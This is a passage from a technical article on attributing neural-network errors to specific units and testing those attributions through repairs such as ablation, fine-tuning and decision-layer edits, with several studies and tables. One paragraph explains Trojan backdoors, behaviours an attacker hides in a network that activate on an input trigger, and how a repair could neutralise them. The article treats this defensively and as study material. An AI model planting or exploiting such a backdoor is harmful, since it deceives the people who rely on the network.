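| Smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median share of the margin removed on the same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
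| Median share removed on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. An experimenter who found only one of these subsets might reasonably, but wrongly, have called it the mechanism behind the answer.

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a starting margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a larger one. The experimenter chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the exact contrast may not hold elsewhere, but it fits the general tendency of samples near the boundary to flip more easily. This means that correcting a misclassified sample provides the least evidence about the cause of the error when the error is easiest to correct.

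These counts cover only subsets of 12 preselected neurons, so there may be many more alternatives in the rest of each model. The experimenter used the margin to identify the separate subsets and did not check them by having the model write out its answers. Part of the effect was general disruption. Copying the same neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contained no information about the relevant intermediate answer, still removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin.

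Other studies of language models have also found many alternative places to make a correction. Wang and Veitch trained edits for 24 randomly chosen attention heads, one head at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as their best edits to the whole model. None of the 5 heads was among those whose activations best identified truthful answers. Sandoval reports that any 8 of 16 even-numbered heads corrected the decimal error, which would give 12,870 different correcting sets. However, his paper also describes each even-numbered head as successful when used alone, which is inconsistent with a threshold of 8 heads.

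*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in language models. It proves that if a model's response is roughly linear near a given state, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour to within a small error. Many different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total, and if the prediction has a large enough margin, the remaining difference does not change it.

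### The case for attribution

An error can have several causes, and a unit whose abnormal activation made the difference is one of them even if a different edit would also have corrected the sample. Allowing only usual values as replacements also rules out many alternative edits as explanations. For example, if class A's usual activations are (2, 1.4, 1), raising unit 2 to 1.4 restores a normal state. Zeroing units 1 and 3 also corrects the sample, but it leaves them at unusual values, so it is no longer a candidate explanation of the error.

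The main reason to trust an attribution more than one based on a single correction is that changing the same unit also corrects other errors of the same kind. Suppose that changing a random unit has a 0.5% chance of correcting any given error. A search through 2,048 units would then find about ten corrections for one sample by chance. But if the experimenter picks one of those units and tests it on 100 unseen errors of the same kind, the expected number of chance corrections is only 0.5. If the unit corrected 30 of the 100, the number of units originally searched could not explain the result.

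In the two-step questions, the effect appears to be specific to the question. The subsets of neurons that most affected one wording of a question also tended to most affect its other wordings, with median rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons removed only 9% to 18% of the margin. A general push towards one answer would not easily explain this difference, though other neurons might also have been able to produce the effect.

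The errors themselves can also show a recurring pattern. Shao and colleagues tested the language model Mistral-7B on arithmetic questions whose correct answers contained each digit equally often. Small digits were even more common as the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer than in the model's answers overall. A bias towards small digits would produce this pattern, so the pattern supports their explanation independently of the answers they corrected by removing neurons.

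A unit can still recur for reasons unrelated to any fault. In the capital-city experiment, the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions and all ten new ones, but its activation was nearly constant. Recurrence is stronger evidence that a unit causes errors when its activation also varies with them. If a weak response in unit 2 leads the network to mistake A for B, then without any intervention, new A samples with low activations in that unit should be misclassified more often than those with normal activations. Raising the unit to its usual level should correct many of the errors and change few of the correct predictions. An upstream fault could still cause the low activations, so the experimenter would need to repeat the comparison in earlier layers to find where activations first become abnormal.

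## Testing an attribution by repairing the model

If a unit is responsible for a type of error, a lasting change aimed at that unit should correct errors of that type that the experimenter has never looked at and break few correct predictions. This is harder than correcting one sample, because an activation edit can use a different unit and value for every image, while a repaired network applies the same change to all of them.

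### Counting what a repair breaks

The *net benefit* of a repair is the number of corrective flips minus the number of adverse flips on a fixed set of test samples:

$$N = n_{\text{wrong to correct}} - n_{\text{correct to wrong}}.$$

Dividing $N$ by the number of samples gives the change in accuracy. In an invented example, a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. Of the 200 errors, 20 are white wolves that the network labels "Malamute", and an experimenter attributes these errors to one unit. The table compares repairing that unit with general retraining.

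| Repair | Wolf errors corrected (of 20) | Other errors corrected (of 180) | Correct predictions broken (of 800) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the blamed unit's weights | 14 | 2 | 6 | +10 |
| Retrain the whole layer | 2 | 60 | 32 | +30 |

The retraining is more useful, but the first repair is better evidence about the unit, because nearly all the errors it corrected are of the type the attribution predicted. Testing an attribution therefore requires counting corrections by type of error as well as measuring the net benefit.

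### Switching off the blamed filters

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, looked for the weights behind an error. Their measure, *parameter-space saliency*, starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to every weight $\theta_i$. For each convolutional filter $k$, they average the size of this gradient over the filter's set of weights $F_k$, then compare the result with the filter's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over the ImageNet validation images:

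$$s_k = \frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i \in F_k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The comparison matters because filters in early layers have larger gradients on average. A high $\hat{s}_k$ means the loss is unusually sensitive to the filter on this image.

They then switched off the most salient filters by setting their weights and the constants of the following normalisation step to zero, so that the next layer would receive only zeros from them. On a single forward pass, this is equivalent to ablating units, where each unit is a whole filter. They repeated the test for every ImageNet validation image that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

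Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%. Switching off 100 random filters lowered it by about 7%, and switching off the 100 least salient had no effect. The share of errors corrected peaked at 12%, with around 30 salient filters off. Switching off random filters corrected errors at a much slower rate and did no better than switching off salient ones at any number up to 100.

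The filters that the attribution identified influence these errors more than most filters do, but 88% of the errors remained even at the peak correction rate. Confidence in the true class changed little, with plotted changes within roughly 2% in either direction. It rose most with about 20 filters turned off, then fell. Most of the confidence that the wrong label lost must therefore have gone to other wrong labels.

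One likely reason is that saliency measures the size of a gradient but not its sign. A filter can rank highly because it responds too weakly to the true class, and zeroing it then makes the error worse. Levin and colleagues point out that switching filters off destroys them instead of correcting them, and that some may be necessary for classifying the image.

They also found that misclassified images have higher saliency on average than correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that salient filters are malfunctioning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the true class's predicted probability approaches one. Misclassified images therefore tend to have larger gradients throughout a network, including in filters that work normally.

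Every image had its own list of filters, so the ablation does not yet test a lasting repair. Levin and colleagues also tracked only misclassified images, so we can't calculate a net benefit.

### Tuning the network on one error

Their second experiment comes closer. For each of thousands of misclassified images, they separately updated the ResNet-50 with a single step of gradient descent, changing at most 1% of the filters. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as updating the entire network.

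For each image, they then looked at the ten misclassified images in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set, with the most similar saliency profiles. None of these neighbours were used in the tuning. Updating the salient filters corrected significantly more of them than updating random or least salient filters, although the plotted share corrected is below 40% for every choice of filters.

This is good evidence that errors with similar profiles have something in common that a small change can affect. It is less clear that the change repaired a fault. The nearest neighbours are mostly errors between the same two classes, in either direction. When the original image is a great Pyrenees that the network calls a kuvasz (another large white dog), the neighbours include other great Pyrenees with the same error and images of a kuvasz that the network calls a great Pyrenees.

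A step that merely favours the label "great Pyrenees" would correct the great Pyrenees that the network had mistaken for kuvaszok. It would cause new errors mainly among kuvaszok that the network had classified correctly, and the test contains none of those. If the step corrected errors in both directions at similar rates, a general push towards one label could not explain the result. The published averages combine the two directions, so they don't show whether the rates were similar.

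### Removing the region that triggers the error

An experimenter can also find candidate units by removing the part of an image that seems to cause the mistake. Levin and colleagues used a photograph of a great white shark with a seal and a boat, for which the ResNet-50 predicted "killer whale" at 78.36% and the correct label at 4.07%. Masking the seal alone did not correct the error, but after the boat was masked too, the model favored "great white shark" by 43.93% to 24.24%. When the researchers pasted the region into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

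The masked copy gives the experimenter a matched correct run, which natural errors usually lack. *AI-Lancet*, a repair method that Zhao, Zhu, Chen and Zhang published in 2021, relies on pairs of this kind. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, describe its steps:

1. Make a copy of the failing input without the region blamed for the error.
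2. Run both versions and find where the network's internal features differ.
3. Rank the units by their part in that difference, and ablate them progressively.
4. Reverse the sign of the units that induce the error, or fine-tune them.

In the last hidden layer, reversing the sign of a unit's contribution has the same effect as changing its activation by $-2a_k$, so it moves every logit twice as far as setting the unit to zero. This can overshoot, as in the three-class example, where zeroing unit 1 leaves class C ahead of the true class by 1 and reversing it leaves C ahead by 1.6.

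Reversal makes more sense for *Trojans*, the subject of the survey. These are behaviours that an attacker hides in a network, which works normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. An experimenter who knows the trigger's position can remove it cleanly. If a unit responds only to the trigger, its activation is zero on ordinary images, so reversing it changes nothing. Such a repair could correct many errors and break almost no correct predictions. Natural errors are harder to repair this way, because a unit that responds to seals or boats will also be active on many images that the network classifies correctly.

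### Weakening a unit's link to one class

Because every class draws on the same units, Ju and colleagues edited the decision layer instead of lowering activations. They retrained it on the original training images with the loss

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\,\left|\frac{p_c}{p'_c} - o\right|,$$

where $p_c/p'_c$ is the ratio of the class's probabilities before and after zeroing the blamed unit. The target $o$ is usually 1, which means that zeroing the unit should make no difference to the class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

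Ju and colleagues' reason for leaving the activations alone is weaker on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. A fully successful penalty would give the unit equal weights for both classes, which has the same effect on the prediction as permanently ablating it. They set $\lambda$ to only 0.001 in this experiment, so the edit may not have come close to equalizing the weights.

They compared the results with those of two other methods that need no labels for the four combinations of bird and background. *JTT* (Just Train Twice) trains a network a second time, and *DISC* uses an additional dataset of concepts and blends training images.

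| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.73% | 79.83% | 66.04% |
| Edited decision layer | 91.35% | 81.31% | 68.38% |
| Edited decision layer, with checkpoint selection | 90.65% | 83.88% | 72.43% |
| JTT | 86.76% | 83.88% | 71.50% |
| DISC | 89.78% | 89.38% | 83.64% |

The edit removed about 7% of the errors in the worst group, or 19% when Ju and colleagues kept the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on the weaker class. DISC removed 52%, so many of the errors left by the edit were correctable. Most of the 19% reduction came with checkpoint selection, and the comparison does not include an ordinarily trained network selected in the same way.

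Average accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the change did more harm than good over the whole test set. This doesn't refute the attribution, because water also helps the model classify real waterbirds correctly. Whether cutting the link between water and a class helps overall depends on how common each combination of bird and background is.

People chose the six water and forest units, so the result tests their judgement as well as the ranking. A small gain could mean that they missed important units, that the penalty was too weak, or that the evidence for the background was spread over many more units. Applying the same penalty to six random units would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

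The loss in other classes is easier to calculate for Food-101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes with 250 test images each. Ju and colleagues penalised three units to help the class with the lowest accuracy, raising its accuracy from 43.2% to 58.0%, or 37 more correct images. But average accuracy fell from 82.65% to 82.20%, or about 114 fewer correct images overall, so the other classes lost about 150. *Class weighting*, which makes errors on chosen classes count for more during training, gained 26 correct images in the target class and about 86 overall without attributing errors to any unit.

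The tests with animal photographs, such as the dogs that always appeared with chairs, checked the attribution more directly. Before and after the edit, Ju and colleagues used a separate method to rank the concepts that best explained the network's errors, and recorded how often the misleading concept was in the top three.

For dogs and chairs, this share fell from 81.7% to 3.7%, and accuracy on dogs without chairs rose, as expected if the attribution is correct. For birds that always appeared on sand, accuracy rose even more, but the share fell only from 94.4% to 89.3%. Either the separate method was wrong about sand, or most of the improvement came from something other than weakening the link to sand.

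The simpler penalty on the class's own logit lowered the share for chairs by 74.4 points, but accuracy fell by 2.74 points, so removing the blamed concept from the list of explanations did not correct the errors.

### Raising the right concepts

In some networks, there is no need to guess what a unit represents. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* edits such a network by raising the activation of every concept that an image's labels mark as present. The weakest edit tested brought accuracy to 87.06% on ImageNet and 83.16% on CUB.

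The control used the same number of concepts per image and kept each concept's overall frequency, but scrambled which unit belonged to which concept. Accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, both lower than with no edit. A general increase in activity therefore can't explain the gain, which depended on raising the right units.

The strength of an edit is a multiple of a high activation value fixed for each dataset. On ImageNet, stronger edits corrected somewhat more errors but made far more correct predictions wrong.

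| Dataset | Strength | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Net benefit (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 41.08% | 2.67% | +2,660 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 51.06% | 7.80% | +1,474 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 52.81% | 17.28% | −2,240 |
| CUB | 0.5 | 60.67% | 9.92% | +388 |
| CUB | 1 | 61.12% | 17.82% | +44 |
| CUB | 2 | 59.43% | 24.46% | −273 |

On ImageNet, the strongest edit corrected about 1,070 more errors than the mildest but broke about 5,970 more correct predictions. Counting only the corrected errors would favor the strongest edit, even though it leaves the network less accurate than before.

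A different edit replaced every activation in the layer with its concept label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. On ImageNet, this corrected 45.71% of the errors but made 49.76% of the correct predictions wrong. Supplying the correct concepts is evidently not enough, because the network also relies on how strongly each unit responds and on concepts that the labels omit.

The main weakness of these results is that the edit uses the correct concept labels, which may reveal the class. The labels came from an object detector, and for training images the experimenters queried it only for concepts on the true class's own list. If they labelled the test images the same way, raising the detected concepts pushes each image towards its true class almost by construction. In a separate check, removing every concept the detector had not been queried for raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly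 as much as the main edit.

The scrambled control doesn't address this, because it destroys the information about both the class and the image. A better control would raise the activations for concepts that are on the true class's list but absent from the image. If that worked equally well, the improvement would come from knowing the class.

This edit is also not a lasting repair, because each image needs its own labels. The paper does include a small lasting repair. Its network tended to predict "barbershop" for pictures of barber chairs, partly because it linked the concept "a customer" more strongly to "barbershop" than to "barber chair". Making the two links equal corrected 5 predictions and broke 2 in a subset of 100 images.

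Seven changes are too few to rule out luck. If each had been equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, at least five would have been corrections about 23% of the time. The attribution also has other support. The experimenters traced the unequal links to the language model that had produced the training targets. That model rated "a customer" as more similar to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31).

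### Why retraining blurs the attribution

Retraining a whole layer can change every weight in it, so a correction may come through units that the experimenter didn't blame. Suppose the experimenter blames unit 1 in the three-class example and retrains the decision layer with a penalty on that unit's link to class B. B's weight on unit 1 falls only from 1.5 to 1.4, but A's weight on unit 3 rises from 1 to 2.2. The logits are now 4.2 for A, 4.05 for B and 3.4 for C, so the network correctly predicts A. The gap between A and B has changed by 1.4, with 0.2 coming from unit 1 and 1.2 from unit 3.

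In a decision layer, the experimenter can calculate this split exactly, because retraining that layer leaves the activations unchanged. If $\Delta$ marks the change in each quantity, the gap between the true class $y$ and a rival $c$ moves by

$$\Delta(z_y - z_c) = \sum_k a_k\,(\Delta w_{y,k} - \Delta w_{c,k}) + \Delta b_y - \Delta b_c.$$

Adding up the terms for the blamed units gives their share of the correction, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. The experimenter can also freeze every weight except those of the blamed units, so that any improvement has to come through them. If the whole layer must change, the experimenter can retrain it twice more for comparison, once without the penalty and once with the penalty on random units.

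The attribution is harder to recover when the repair passes through a second model. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) first train a simple model, based on named concepts, to imitate a classifier on classes the classifier often confuses. They set to zero the weights of the concepts that contribute most to the errors, then train the original classifier to imitate the corrected model. This raised accuracy by at most 2.64%.

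The edit to the simple model is precise, but the original classifier can learn to reproduce the corrected outputs by changing any of its weights. The improvement suggests that the simple model captured something useful about the errors, but it doesn't show which units in the original classifier caused them.

If a fixed change to one unit's weights corrects unseen errors of the same type and breaks few correct predictions, those errors probably share a dependence on the unit that most correct predictions lack. Correcting a single sample can't show this. In both cases, the fault may still lie in an earlier layer.
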